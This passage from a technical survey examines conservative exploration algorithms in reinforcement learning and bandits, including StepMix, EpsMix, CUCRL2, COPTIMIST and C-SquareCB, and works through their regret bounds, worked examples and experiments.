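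The table applies each kind of accounting to the simulated bandit in the situation above, with 1,400 default plays in 2,000 rounds. The last column shows how long a learner that knows nothing about the alternatives must play the default arm before it can try one, if the observed average equals the true mean.

| Treatment of V_b | Pessimistic total the alternatives need | Default plays before the first exploration |
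|---|---|---|
| Known | 200 | 9 |
| One upper bound on the net count | 245 | 9 |
| Shared part cancelled, the rest bounded separately | 277 | about 100 |
| Credit and bar bounded separately | 561 | more than 26,000 |

The last row differs from the second by N_0 times the width of the default arm's interval. This difference grows like the square root of N_0, while the savings from default plays grow in proportion to N_0 and eventually exceed it. That happens only once the interval's half-width has shrunk to about κ/2, which takes on the order of 1/κ² default plays. Cancelling the shared part first, as Kazerouni and colleagues do, reduces the waste by a factor of α.

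Cheng's simulations, described in the section on bandits, also support this. When the earlier data came only from the baseline, the learner that bounded its own rewards and the baseline's separately returned to the baseline far more often than the one that bounded the difference between them.

On the machine, the separate treatment can stop exploration altogether for a long time. Suppose the data place the jamming probability at normal speed between 0.015 and 0.025 and the restart probability between 0.06 and 0.10. The baseline's gain is then between 0.706 and 0.870. With α = 0.1, the learner requires 0.9 × 0.870 = 0.783 per step but counts only 0.706 for each step under the baseline, so each of these steps lowers the estimated budget by 0.077, when it actually raises the true budget by 0.08.

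The estimate starts to rise only when the learner knows both probabilities to within about 13%, which takes roughly 600 jams, or 40,000 steps. CUCRL2 never revises these credits, just as it never revises those for exploratory episodes, so the early ones stay very low. Garcelon and colleagues call the approach "very pessimistic" and think better ones may exist. Their regret theorem applies only when the gain and bias are known.

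Applying one bound to the net count would also help here, but the learner has to cover transients, so a positive net count no longer guarantees compliance. The learner should therefore multiply a positive count by a lower bound on the gain. In the example, each baseline step would then add at least 0.07 to the estimated budget, apart from the allowances for transients.

The baseline's value is easier to estimate when the process restarts in the same state every episode. The returns of the baseline episodes are then independent samples with mean V_b, and the learner can average them without a model of the process.

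### What LCBCE must know

Yang and colleagues make conflicting statements about whether their second algorithm, LCBCE, requires the baseline's value, V_b, to be known. When they define the problem, they assume that V_b is known and refer readers to Wu and colleagues for the case where it is unknown. In the introduction and the section on LCBCE, they present the algorithm as a method for a baseline whose gap and value are both unknown.

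LCBCE as published needs the baseline's value, V_b, though not the baseline gap. The pseudocode takes V_b as an input, adds αV_b to the algorithm's savings after each baseline episode, and uses V_b in the test that decides whether to explore. According to the text, the learner can compute the estimated shortfall without the baseline's parameters, but each term in that sum is (1−α)V_b minus a lower bound.

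A version that learns V_b is easy to construct. The learner sums the lower bounds of its exploratory policies, including the proposed one, adds the net count times an upper bound on V_b, and explores if the total is at least zero. With returns between 0 and H, about H²/Δ_b² baseline episodes are enough, up to logarithms, to bring the upper bound within Δ_b/2 of the true value. Those episodes add regret of at most H²/Δ_b, and over T episodes never more than about H√T, which is below the order of the base learner's own regret in a tabular process. Afterwards the margin is at least κ + Δ_b/2, so the required savings at most double. Yang and colleagues state that not knowing V_b changes the regret only by a constant factor, which is correct for the modified algorithm, although they do not write it out.

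### Comparisons do not reveal the value

In some settings, the learner cannot estimate the baseline's value however much data it collects. For example, a learner that only sees which of two items a user prefers can estimate the difference between their utilities, but not the utilities themselves. Raising every item's utility by the same amount would not change the user's choices, but it would increase the allowed loss, which is a fraction of the baseline's utility.

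*Conservative Dueling Bandits* works this out for a linear model. Comparisons carry no information about an offset shared by all utilities, so the uncertainty about an item's absolute utility never falls below a fixed level. A test that relies on the resulting confidence set can send the learner back to the baseline in a constant share of rounds, which makes regret grow in proportion to time. If the operator supplies the baseline's utilities, the learner can use a different test that requires estimating only differences from the baseline, and the supplied utilities determine the allowed loss. Knowing V_b therefore helps beyond the start of learning.

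### When the value changes

All these methods assume that the baseline's value stays the same, or changes only in ways the model can predict. Suppose a learner plays only the default arm for 10,000 rounds and earns 0.5 per round. The arm's value then rises to 0.6, but the learner doesn't observe this because it spends the next 5,000 rounds exploring other arms. With α = 0.1, the learner must earn at least 90% of what the default arm would have earned over all 15,000 rounds, which is 7,200. If it still uses 0.5 as the arm's value, it calculates the requirement as 6,750.

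Learning the baseline's value online barely helps. The upper bound after 10,000 default plays is about 0.54, and the modified test of Wu and colleagues passes with a total of 6,899. The interval is narrow because the learner has so much old data. Even if it played only the default arm from then on, it would need about 45,000 more plays before the interval contained 0.6. A fall in the baseline's value makes the learner too cautious. If the default arm dropped to 0.4, the learner would keep requiring 0.45 for each exploratory round when 0.36 is enough.

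CLUCB can handle changes such as a December peak if the operator knows the baseline's reward in each round. The variant for an unknown baseline can handle them if the season is among the features. In both cases the feature weights must stay fixed, so a change in customers' tastes invalidates the confidence set.

CUCRL2 pools all its observations into one model. If the machine ages and its jamming probability at normal speed doubles to 0.04, the baseline's gain falls from 0.80 to 0.67. A learner given the old gain as an input requires any new policy to earn 0.72 per step, which is more than the baseline's current gain. Budget-Exploration does not react to such changes after it hands over to the base learner.

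What the learner must estimate also depends on the form of the constraint. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023), which does not deal with conservative exploration, studies a model in which nature adds the same changing amount to every arm's reward, so the differences between arms stay constant. In this model, a constraint that allows a fixed loss κ depends only on κ and those differences, while a fractional constraint also depends on the changing reward level. The learner would still have to compare arms within the same period, because averages from different periods reflect the drift as well as the arms' merits.

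The methods of Müller and colleagues and of *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, described in the previous section, don't use a fixed V_b. They keep estimating the baseline's loss, so they tolerate drift, but they need a baseline that tries every arm. *Three Worlds* advises checking a conservative wrapper's assumptions before applying its guarantee in a setting with drift.

An operator with a single default arm can permanently send it a small share of traffic to keep the estimate of its value current. With 5% of 10,000 daily visitors, collecting the 1,060 records needed for an error of κ = 0.05 takes about two days, and reaching an error of κ/10 takes seven months. The operator can therefore detect a large shift quickly but cannot follow a seasonal value precisely. Keeping 5% of traffic on the default arm adds 5% of the baseline gap to the regret in every round, or 0.005 in the simulated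 bandit, for as long as the system runs.

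## Requiring every episode to be nearly as good as the baseline

Under the cumulative constraint, a learner that has followed the baseline for 1,000 episodes may then run 111 episodes with a return of zero. If each episode is a patient's treatment, the good care of the first 1,000 patients does nothing for the next 111. Li and colleagues therefore apply the constraint to each episode separately. If π_k is the policy the learner runs in episode k, they require

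V^{π_k} ≥ V_b − κ for every episode k,

with probability at least 1−δ for the whole run. A learner that meets this condition also meets the cumulative constraint with the same κ.

Under the per-episode constraint, the learner cannot carry unused κ over to later episodes. Suppose again that V_b = 5 and κ = 0.5. After nine baseline episodes, the cumulative constraint lets the learner run one episode of a policy that might earn nothing. The per-episode constraint never lets it run that policy with probability 1, however many baseline episodes it has run.

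The learner can still run the new policy with a small probability. A policy's value is an average, so if the learner picks the new policy with probability p and the baseline otherwise, its value is at least (1−p)·5. This bound is at least 4.5 when p is at most 0.1. With p = 0.1, the learner tries the new policy in one episode out of ten on average, as often as the cumulative constraint would have allowed, but the exploration is spread evenly over the episodes.

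Like the cumulative constraint, this one applies to expected returns, so the robot that Li and colleagues want to protect while it learns to walk could satisfy it in every episode and still have a 10% chance of falling in each one.

### StepMix

StepMix, the main algorithm of Li and colleagues, assumes that every episode starts in the same state and that the rewards are known but the transition probabilities are not. It takes the threshold γ = V_b − κ as input. Before each episode, it does the following.

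1. It computes an optimistic policy with a backward pass like UCBVI's, using a bonus that depends on how much the next state's value varies.
2. It forms H+1 candidate policies. Candidate h follows the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy from then on. Candidate H is the baseline itself, and candidate 0 is the optimistic policy.
3. It computes a lower confidence bound on the value of each candidate.
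4. It finds the smallest h for which this bound is at least γ. If h is 0, it runs the optimistic policy. If no candidate passes, it runs the baseline. Otherwise it mixes candidates h and h−1 so that the lower bound of the mixture is exactly γ.

For example, suppose γ is 4.5 and an episode has ten steps. Candidates 3 and 4 have lower bounds of 3.8 and 4.8. StepMix gives candidate 3 a weight of 0.3, since 0.3 × 3.8 + 0.7 × 4.8 = 4.5. The two candidates differ only in step 4, so the learner follows the baseline for three steps, takes the optimistic action in step 4 with probability 0.3, and follows the optimistic policy from step 5.

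Averaging the lower bounds this way works only because the candidates differ in a single step. Every episode passes through step 4 exactly once, so flipping a coin at that step has the same effect as choosing between the two candidates at the start. If the learner flipped a new coin at every step, it would follow action sequences that belong to neither candidate, which the two lower bounds would not cover.

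The candidates also let the learner start exploring near the end of an episode. With rewards of at most 1 per step, a bad action in the last step lowers the return by at most 1, however little the learner knows about that action.

The learner cannot explore until its data show that some candidate clears γ, which may take a long time with the formulas as printed. For example, with five states, five actions, three steps, 100,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, one term of the lower bound subtracts about 16,400/n after n visits to a state-action pair at a given step. A whole episode earns at most 3.

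### EpsMix

A second algorithm, EpsMix, chooses only between the optimistic policy and the baseline, with no intermediate candidates. It picks one at random at the start of the episode and runs it to the end. If their lower bounds are 0 and 4.8, and γ is 4.5, it picks the optimistic policy with probability 0.0625, or once in 16 episodes on average.

EpsMix and StepMix both satisfy the constraint only on average over their coin flips. Li and colleagues call EpsMix less conservative because the policy its coin selects may have a value below the threshold, but this can happen in StepMix too. StepMix's coin flip in step 4 amounts to a choice between two candidates, and candidate 3 may well be worth less than 4.5. The two algorithms differ only in degree, because StepMix can fall back on a candidate that departs from the baseline only late in the episode.

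### Why mixing still yields data

The proof shows that the learner acts conservatively in only a limited number of episodes, however long it runs, even if it gets data on an optimistic action only once in 16 episodes.

Whenever StepMix does not run the optimistic policy in full, its lower bound for the policy it does run is at most γ. Each candidate starts with some steps of the baseline, and the best way to finish the episode from there is worth at least V_b, because continuing with the baseline is one of the options. The upper bound is therefore at least V_b. The two bounds are at least κ apart, so the value of the policy about to be run is uncertain by at least κ. The episode then provides data on the states and actions that cause this uncertainty, in proportion to how often the policy visits them.

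The uncertainty that a learner can encounter in this way is limited. Summed over n episodes, it is at most of order √(H³SAn) + H³S²A, up to logarithms. If the learner holds back in n episodes, then κn is at most this sum, so n is at most of order

H³SA·(1/κ² + S/κ).

Each of these episodes adds Δ_b to the regret, apart from the learning error that the first terms below already cover. The regret of StepMix after K episodes is then at most of order

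√(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SAΔ_b·(1/κ² + S/κ).

Li and colleagues prove the same bound for EpsMix, though their summary table gives only the square-root and 1/κ² terms. If γ is zero, every policy passes the test, so the learner never restricts its exploration and the last term disappears.

The theorem describes only how regret grows. In the explicit bound, the 1/κ² term has a factor of 4608·e²⁶, which is about 900 trillion.

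### Experiments with StepMix and EpsMix

Li and colleagues tested the algorithms on a randomly generated process with five states, five actions and three steps, averaging ten runs. The baseline was a Boltzmann policy, which favours actions with a high optimal value but gives every action some chance. Both algorithms stayed with the baseline at first and then converged to the optimal policy, without violating the constraint in any setting. EpsMix converged slightly faster. A higher threshold delayed convergence, and a better baseline improved returns throughout. An unconstrained learner, BPI-UCBVI, also converged but violated the constraint in the early episodes.

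These are easy conditions for a conservative learner. The baseline tries every action, so the learner gets data on all of them without risk. With three steps and random transitions, a bad action also does little lasting harm. The tests show that the algorithms work as intended, but they give little evidence of how the algorithms would perform with a fixed baseline in a process where mistakes are hard to undo.

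Li and colleagues also tested the case where the operator has only logged data from an unknown policy that is known to clear the threshold. The learner first extracts a baseline from the log with a pessimistic offline method, then passes it to StepMix. Half of the logged policy's margin over γ is set aside for errors in this first stage, which leaves the other half, κ′, for exploration. Their theorem requires a log of order H⁵SA/κ′² episodes. In the experiment γ was 2.2 and no policy can earn more than 3, so κ′ was at most 0.4 and the theorem requires at least 38,000 logged episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The experiment used logs of 5,000 and 8,000 episodes, and the results were hardly worse.

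### The price of the stricter constraint

The cumulative constraint adds regret of order H³SAΔ_b/(κ(κ + Δ_b)), and the lower bound of Yang and colleagues shows that no algorithm can improve on this order. The same lower bound applies to the per-episode constraint, since that is stricter. Li and colleagues say that their extra term differs from it by "a small constant factor", but the ratio of 1/κ² to 1/(κ(κ + Δ_b)) is

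1 + Δ_b/κ,

which grows without limit as κ shrinks. The table gives the added regret in units of H³SAΔ_b, for Δ_b = 1 and S = 20, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| κ | Cumulative constraint: 1/(κ(κ + Δ_b)) | StepMix: 1/κ² | StepMix: S/κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 4 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.005 | 199 | 40,000 | 4,000 |

When κ is large, the omitted term S/κ is the larger term. When κ, the allowed loss, is small, halving it quadruples StepMix's penalty but only doubles the penalty under the cumulative constraint. The claim of near-optimality is therefore sound if κ is at least comparable to Δ_b and S is small. Otherwise, the result leaves open whether the stricter per-episode constraint requires a larger penalty or whether a better algorithm or proof would close the gap.

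StepMix and EpsMix may explore less than they safely could, because they always mix with the original baseline, even after the learner has found a better policy that could serve as the fallback. With the original baseline worth 5 and a threshold of 4.5, the learner can try an unknown policy with probability 0.1. If it fell back on a policy worth 5.9 instead, it could do so with probability 0.24.

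### When the constraint concerns a separate cost

Methods for constrained decision processes also handle the per-episode constraint, as the special case in which the cost of a step is 1 minus its reward. OptPess-LP (2021) and DOPE (2022) both start from a known safe policy. They then use a linear program to find the policy with the highest return under an optimistic estimate of the rewards, among those that are safe even under a pessimistic estimate of the costs.

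Li and colleagues give their regret as

√(H⁶S³AK)/κ for OptPess-LP and √(H⁶S²AK)/κ for DOPE.

In the bounds for both DOPE and OptPess-LP, 1/κ multiplies the term that grows with K, so the constraint's effect on the bound does not fade as the run gets longer. With 20 states, ten steps and κ = 0.5, DOPE's bound is about 280 times the unconstrained order √(H³SAK), and OptPess-LP's is about 1,300 times that order. For StepMix, the constraint adds only a fixed amount, which matters less as the run goes on. DOPE+, a 2025 successor to DOPE, improves the dependence on episode length by a factor of √H but still multiplies √K by 1/κ.

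Li and colleagues also compared the methods on a process with four states, two actions and three steps. No method violated the constraint. DOPE was the first to depart from the baseline policy but ended with much higher regret than StepMix and EpsMix. OptPess-LP did not depart from it during the run, so its regret grew in proportion to time.

Much of the difference in the bounds arises because a separate cost makes safe learning inherently harder. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) proves this for a setting in which an adversary may change the losses from episode to episode while the costs follow a fixed distribution. In its hard case, the best action's cost is either exactly at the limit or about 1/√T above it, where T is the number of episodes. The learner cannot tell these apart within the run, so it must give up a little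 reward in every episode to be safe. The total reward given up grows like √T/ρ, where ρ is the largest safety margin that any policy has.

Conservative exploration avoids this difficulty because reward and cost are the same signal. The optimal policy's value exceeds the threshold by κ + Δ_b, so the learner does not have to stay close to the threshold once it has learned enough.

### Replacing the baseline with a safer policy

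Zuo and Stradi's upper bound is also relevant to the gap that StepMix leaves. They analyze S-OPS, an earlier algorithm that mixes whole policies at the start of each episode, much as EpsMix does. Its regret depends on d, the margin by which the original baseline satisfies the constraint. For margins below 1, Zuo and Stradi improve the proven bound from √T/d² to √T/d. But d may be far smaller than ρ, and then the bound is still large because the learner falls back on a baseline with little margin.

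Their own algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a better one. In each round of the search it finds the policy that has the largest margin under an optimistic estimate, and then evaluates the same policy pessimistically. If the pessimistic margin is at least half the optimistic estimate of ρ, the policy becomes the new baseline and the search ends. Otherwise, the learner collects more data by mixing that policy with the original baseline, with weights that keep every episode safe. After the search it runs S-OPS with the new baseline. The regret is of order

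√T/ρ + 1/(dρ),

leaving out the dependence on states, actions and episode length. With d = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and a million episodes, the bound for S-OPS is 100,000 and the bound for MA-OPS 11,000, ignoring constants.

Zuo and Stradi also prove that the term 1/(dρ) is unavoidable in their setting. Suppose the learner has two promising actions. One satisfies the constraint with margin ρ and the other violates it, but the learner does not know which is which. It can try them with a total probability of at most about d/ρ per episode. Each try yields information of order ρ², so an episode yields about dρ on average, and the learner needs about 1/(dρ) episodes to tell the actions apart.

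If the cost of a step is 1 minus its reward, d becomes κ and ρ becomes κ + Δ_b. The number of episodes the search needs then depends on κ through 1/(κ(κ + Δ_b)), as the cumulative penalty does. This suggests an improvement to StepMix that neither paper describes, in which the learner would first run the search of MA-OPS and then use the resulting policy as StepMix's baseline. That policy's value is at least halfway between the threshold and the optimum, so StepMix would have a slack of at least (κ + Δ_b)/2.

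An episode of the search loses at most κ + Δ_b relative to the optimal policy. By Zuo and Stradi's bound on the search length, the total loss in the search is at most of order H⁴S²A/κ. The penalty would then grow like 1/κ for small κ, so the per-episode constraint by itself does not force growth like 1/κ². This bound is better than StepMix's only if κ is below about Δ_b/(HS), which is 0.005 for Δ_b = 1, 10 steps and 20 states. Unlike StepMix, the search also requires a known lower bound on the baseline's value. How the penalty should depend on H and S remains open.

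### Overriding the learner within an episode

*Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) goes further. Its constraint applies to every step and compares the learner with the best policy that the data so far support. Once a treatment has proved good, the learner must use it or something only slightly worse. The final version appeared in 2023, the same year as StepMix.

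In each episode, the reference policy is the one with the highest pessimistic value given all earlier data. The learner's deficit at a step is the value of continuing with the reference policy minus the value of taking the chosen action and then following the reference policy. With high probability, the running sum of deficits must not exceed a budget η at any step of any episode. Because negative deficits count as zero, a good decision late in a patient's treatment cannot make up for a bad one early on, as it could under a condition on the policy's overall value.

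The algorithm follows UCBVI's optimistic policy and adds up an upper bound on each deficit. When the sum exceeds η/2, it switches to the reference policy for the rest of the episode. This is safe if deviating from any policy for a single action never lowers the return by more than η/2.

With a simple override of this kind, the learner would explore only at the start of each episode and might never try anything in states that occur later, so its regret would grow in proportion to time. Xu and colleagues solve this by resuming the exploration where it stopped. The algorithm records the state in which it switched to the reference policy. In the next episode it follows the reference policy until it reaches that state, then returns to the optimistic policy. Once the steps taken under the optimistic policy add up to H, it treats them as one episode of UCBVI and updates that policy.

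This requires the learner to find the recorded state again. Xu and colleagues assume that every policy gets from any state to any other within H/2 steps on average. Death or discharge breaks this assumption, since a patient does not return from either to an earlier state. The assumption about single actions also excludes the most dangerous cases, where one wrong decision does great harm. The stitching is flawed too, because the printed rule resumes the optimistic policy at the current step of the new episode instead of the step where it stopped. The best action can depend on how many steps remain, so the pieces do not always form an episode that UCBVI would have produced.

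The protection also depends on the data, and the algorithm as published starts with none. Its pessimistic estimates are therefore equally low for every action, so the first reference policy is arbitrary. The first patients are protected only against doing much worse than they would under that policy. An operator would have to start the algorithm with existing records to give them real protection.

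Xu and colleagues prove a regret bound whose leading terms, for N episodes, are of order

√(H³SAN) + (H³S/η)·√(HAN).

They describe the effect of the constraint as a constant factor, which is correct in terms of growth with N, but the factor is large. With 20 states, five actions, ten steps, η = 5 and a million episodes, the explicit second term is almost a thousand times the first. The proof adds up the learner's uncertainty over all episodes, including those without an override. Counting only the episodes with an override, as Li and colleagues do with those in which StepMix holds back, would probably make this term a fixed amount.

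The first experiment simulates treatment decisions for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using a database of intensive-care records. The algorithm's regret levelled off at a similar rate to the regret of UCBVI and conservative UCBVI, and was closer to theirs for larger η. The algorithm satisfied the constraint "most of the time", while the other two violated it much more often, even with generous budgets. This falls short of the theorem's guarantee, which allows no violations except with a small probability. The comparison favours the algorithm in one respect, since conservative UCBVI is designed for a cumulative constraint with a fixed baseline.

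The second experiment simulates drug treatment for HIV, where the patient's condition varies continuously. A neural network replaces the lookup table of values, and the reference policy comes from conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic method for learning from previously collected data. The algorithm resumes exploring when the patient's condition is close enough to the recorded state. The algorithm violated the constraint far less often than ordinary deep Q-learning. The table gives the highest return that each method reached within 1,000 episodes.

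| Method | Highest return (millions) |
|---|---|
| Override, η = 40 | 3.84 ± 0.04 |
| Override, η = 60 | 3.72 ± 0.09 |
| Override, η = 100 | 3.78 ± 0.03 |
| Conservative Q-learning alone | 3.75 ± 0.09 |
| Q-learning with random exploration | 3.82 ± 0.04 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that planned exploration improves on conservative Q-learning. Their results hardly support this, because the ranges overlap, the middle budget did worse than conservative Q-learning, and a larger budget did not bring a higher return. The evidence that planned exploration reduces violations is clearer.

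### Stage-wise constraints in linear bandits

In a bandit, an episode is a single round, so the per-episode constraint becomes the stage-wise requirement from the section on bandits, that each action's mean reward be at least 1−α times the baseline's. Earlier algorithms choose only from actions that the data show to be safe. Because the mean reward is linear in the features, the learner can also explore by moving a little way from the baseline action. If an action's features are a weighted average of the baseline's (95%) and a random alternative's (5%), its mean reward is the same weighted average of their mean rewards.

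*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, from 2026, uses this idea to learn many related tasks at once, such as recommendations for different groups of customers. Each task has its own weights for d features, but the weights of all T tasks depend on the same r underlying factors, with r much smaller than d. In the first phase, which lasts √N of the N rounds, each task mixes its baseline action with a random direction. If the baseline's mean reward is 0.5, α is 0.1 and the random direction has a mean reward of at least −0.5, a weight of 5% on the random direction is safe.

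After that the algorithm estimates the shared factors and each task's weights, and plays the action that looks best. It updates the estimates only a few times (after rounds 100, 1,000 and 3,162 if there are 10,000 rounds). In these later phases it never checks an action against the requirement and never returns to the baseline. Instead, it relies on the estimates being accurate enough that the action that looks best falls short of the optimum by at most κ + Δ_b, where κ is α times the baseline's reward. If the first phase yields too little data, nothing prevents the algorithm from violating the requirement. How much data is enough depends on the noise and on properties of the unknown weights.

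The method also requires actions that can be blended. An advertiser can shift 5% of a budget to an untested channel, but a web page usually can't be 95% the old one and 5% a random alternative. Choosing the alternative with 5% probability would satisfy the constraint only on average.

The paper states a regret of order √(rNT) over N rounds and all T tasks together, compared with dT√N for learning each task separately. For d = 100 features, r = 2 factors and T = 100 tasks, this would be about 700 times smaller, ignoring constants. The proof of this rate is doubtful. It bounds the estimation error in the later phases by a constant that does not fall with time, then gets √N instead of N by treating the errors of different rounds as independent Gaussian noise, which largely cancels out. But the regret of a round is never negative, so it cannot cancel across rounds. The paper calls the Gaussian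 assumption restrictive after the first phase, when the learner chooses actions by their estimated reward.

In experiments on synthetic data and film ratings, the algorithm satisfied the constraint throughout and did better than the methods it was compared with. The synthetic rewards had noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001, so even a short first phase gives the very accurate estimates that the algorithm's safety depends on.

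## Conservative exploration without a model of the environment

Conservative UCBVI and CUCRL2 evaluate an untried policy by simulating it pessimistically in a model built from visit counts. Counting works when there are 20 states, but a robot arm with six joints already has a trillion states when each joint's angle is rounded to one of 100 values, so a learner will hardly ever visit the same state twice.

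Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, note that a provably good model is possible only in restricted cases, such as processes with few states. Q-learning needs no model because it learns the values of actions directly. But the versions with guarantees bound the value of the optimal policy, whereas the constraint applies to the policy the learner is about to run. Yang and colleagues' recipe for LCBCE fails for the same reason. Daoudi and colleagues instead reuse episodes from earlier policies.

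### Reweighting old episodes

Suppose an episode has two steps. In each step the learner goes left or right, and it earns 1 for going right. The old policy goes right with probability 0.5. A new policy, which the learner has never run, would go right with probability 0.8. The learner has four episodes from the old policy, one for each sequence of actions.

| Actions | Return | Probability under the old policy | Probability under the new policy | Weight |
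|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | 2 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| right, left | 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| left, right | 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| left, left | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

An episode's importance weight is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Multiplying each episode's return by its weight and averaging the results gives (5.12 + 0.64 + 0.64 + 0)/4 = 1.6, which is the new policy's true value, 2 × 0.8.

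In general, the probability of an episode also depends on the probability of each change of state, which the learner does not know. These probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. That leaves only the action probabilities, which the learner knows because it chose the policies. The number of states therefore does not matter. But the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. If it never went right, its episodes contain no information about going right.

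The estimate gets worse quickly as episodes get longer, because each step multiplies the weight by another ratio. With ten steps, an episode in which the old policy always went right has a weight of 1.6¹⁰ ≈ 110 and occurs once in 1,024 episodes. Most other episodes have weights near zero, so the estimate rests on a few rare ones. The average squared weight, v, measures how uneven the weights are. As a rule of thumb, n old episodes contain about as much information as n/v episodes of the new policy.

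Daoudi and colleagues limit the size of the weights in two ways. First, they compare the new policy with the mixture of all earlier policies instead of a single one. If the learner has run the new policy in a tenth of the episodes, no weight can exceed 10, however different the other policies were. Second, they cap each weight at a level that rises with the amount of data. In the two-step example, a cap of 2 lowers the estimate from 1.6 to 1.32. Because returns cannot be negative, a cap can only lower the estimate on average, which is the safe direction.

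The capped estimate from n episodes then lies within

2.75·R·√(v·ln(1/δ)/n)

of the policy's true value, where R is the largest possible return and each side of the interval fails with probability at most δ. (The paper also covers weights whose average square is infinite, for which the interval shrinks more slowly.) The table shows how fast the estimate deteriorates as the new policy departs from the old one. The last column assumes ten steps and δ = 0.01.

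| New policy's chance of going right | v for 10 steps | v for 50 steps | Old episodes needed for a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3,500 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 7 | 5,100 |
| 0.7 | 4.4 | 1,670 | 15,300 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 4.8 million | 75,000 |
| 0.9 | 141 | 55 billion | 489,000 |

Only the risk of overestimating a policy matters for the constraint, and the theorem behind this margin has a factor of 1.75 for that risk instead of 2.75. The safety test could use the smaller factor, which would reduce the number of episodes needed for the same margin by 60%.

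The learner can avoid the dependence on episode length by drawing the parameters of a deterministic policy at random before the episode and following that policy to the end. The weight is then the ratio of the probabilities of drawing those parameters under the new and old distributions, with no product over steps. However, v now grows with the number of parameters. If each parameter has a normal distribution and its new mean is one standard deviation from the old one, v is 2.7 for one parameter and about 22,000 for ten.

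### COPTIMIST and its budget test

COPTIMIST adds a budget test to OPTIMIST, an unconstrained algorithm from 2019. Before each episode, it selects the policy with the highest estimated return plus margin. It then sums the estimated return minus the margin for this policy and every policy it has run so far. If the sum is at least (1−α)V_b times the number of episodes, it runs the selected policy, and otherwise it runs the baseline. The margin is widest for policies that differ most from the old ones, and a wide margin makes a policy more likely to be selected but lowers its value in the test.

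As written, the test also counts the baseline's own episodes at their lower bound, even though V_b is known. In the ten-step example, with V_b = 5 and α = 0.1, that bound reaches the required 4.5 only after about 14,000 baseline episodes. The proof uses V_b for these episodes instead, which lets the learner first try the new policy after about 65 episodes.

The theorem states that COPTIMIST satisfies the constraint in every episode with probability at least 1−δ. When v is finite, its regret after K episodes is of order

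√K + Δ_b/(κ(κ + Δ_b)),

leaving out v and logarithms. This is the same dependence on κ as in the reduction of Yang and colleagues.

However, the constant v is large. Daoudi and colleagues assume a finite bound on it that holds for any policy in the set and any earlier sequence of policies. Deterministic policies that act directly on states violate this assumption, because an episode that is possible under one may be impossible under another. If the policies in the ten-step example go right with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, the bound on v is about 131,000. The published theorem squares this constant in the penalty, although the proof needs only its first power.

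The proof also has a gap when the set of policies is continuous. It uses an inequality that is valid for a policy fixed in advance, but the learner chose its policy because the same data made that policy look good. For a finite set, the proof avoids this problem by covering all policies at once.

Daoudi and colleagues tested COPTIMIST on a grid like the one Garcelon and colleagues used, with α = 0.1. Neither COPTIMIST nor conservative UCBVI ever violated the constraint, and conservative UCBVI had lower regret. The task was easy in one respect, since each candidate policy took the optimal action with some probability and the learner only had to find the best value of a single parameter.

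The second test was MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Positions and speeds are continuous, and an episode has 300 steps. The policy had two adjustable parameters. The baseline came from a half-finished training run and earned 17 per episode. With α = 0.5, COPTIMIST again never violated the constraint and earned almost as much as OPTIMIST, which learned faster but violated the constraint for some time. The experimenters capped the margin at 20 to get this result. With a cap of 100, learning took more than 5,000 episodes. Because of the lower cap, the theorem does not cover the lack of violations, which was observed in five runs.

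### The deep-learning variant

Neural-network policies have thousands of parameters, so importance weights are useless for them. Daoudi and colleagues therefore propose a general scheme with three replaceable parts: a learning algorithm, a method for evaluating its policies from old data, and a method for estimating how uncertain those evaluations are.

The evaluation uses fitted Q-evaluation, which works backwards from the last step and trains a network to predict, for each state and action, the reward plus the value of continuing with the policy being evaluated. The uncertainty estimate is how much the predictions vary, either when the calculation is repeated on random resamples of the data or across several trained networks. The lower bound is the average prediction minus a multiple of that variation.

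Neither method gives a guaranteed bound. Resampling yields intervals that are correct only in the limit of unlimited data. Networks trained on overlapping data can all produce the same wrong value. Daoudi and colleagues found that the pessimistic estimates were still too high in the larger problems, so they had to use a value smaller than α in the test.

Daoudi and colleagues tested the scheme on three standard simulated tasks, with three runs each. On CartPole, where a moving cart has to balance a pole, the conservative version of the deep Q-learning algorithm DQN behaved much like the baseline at first and then reached the maximum return. Ordinary DQN violated the constraint heavily at the beginning. On Cheetah and Hopper, where simulated robots learn to run and hop, a conservative version of the SAC algorithm with α = 0.2 was safe "most of the time", but the paper gives no violation rates.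 The baselines in these tests produced useful data, which Daoudi and colleagues say helped the conservative learner converge faster.

### Neural networks in contextual bandits

Function approximation is easier to analyse in a contextual bandit, where an action has no effect on later rounds. *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (2019) introduced NeuralUCB, which uses a neural network to compute upper confidence bounds, and claimed a near-optimal regret guarantee. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) cites later work showing that NeuralUCB's regret bound can grow in proportion to time in the worst case. So although a conservative version of NeuralUCB would be a natural next step after CLUCB, the linear algorithm of Kazerouni and colleagues, the 2025 paper avoids confidence bounds on individual actions.

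Their algorithm, C-SquareCB, relies on a regression method that predicts the cost of each action. It plays the action with the lowest predicted cost most of the time and every other action with probability

1/(K + γ·gap),

where K is the number of actions, gap is the difference in predicted cost and γ controls how strongly the algorithm favours the best-looking action. With five actions, γ = 100 and a gap of 0.1 for each alternative, each alternative has a probability of 6.7% and the best-looking action 73%.

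The safety test adds up the predicted costs of past exploratory rounds, the predicted cost of the proposed action and the known costs of past baseline rounds. To this it adds a margin of

16·√(m·(Reg + ln(4/δ))),

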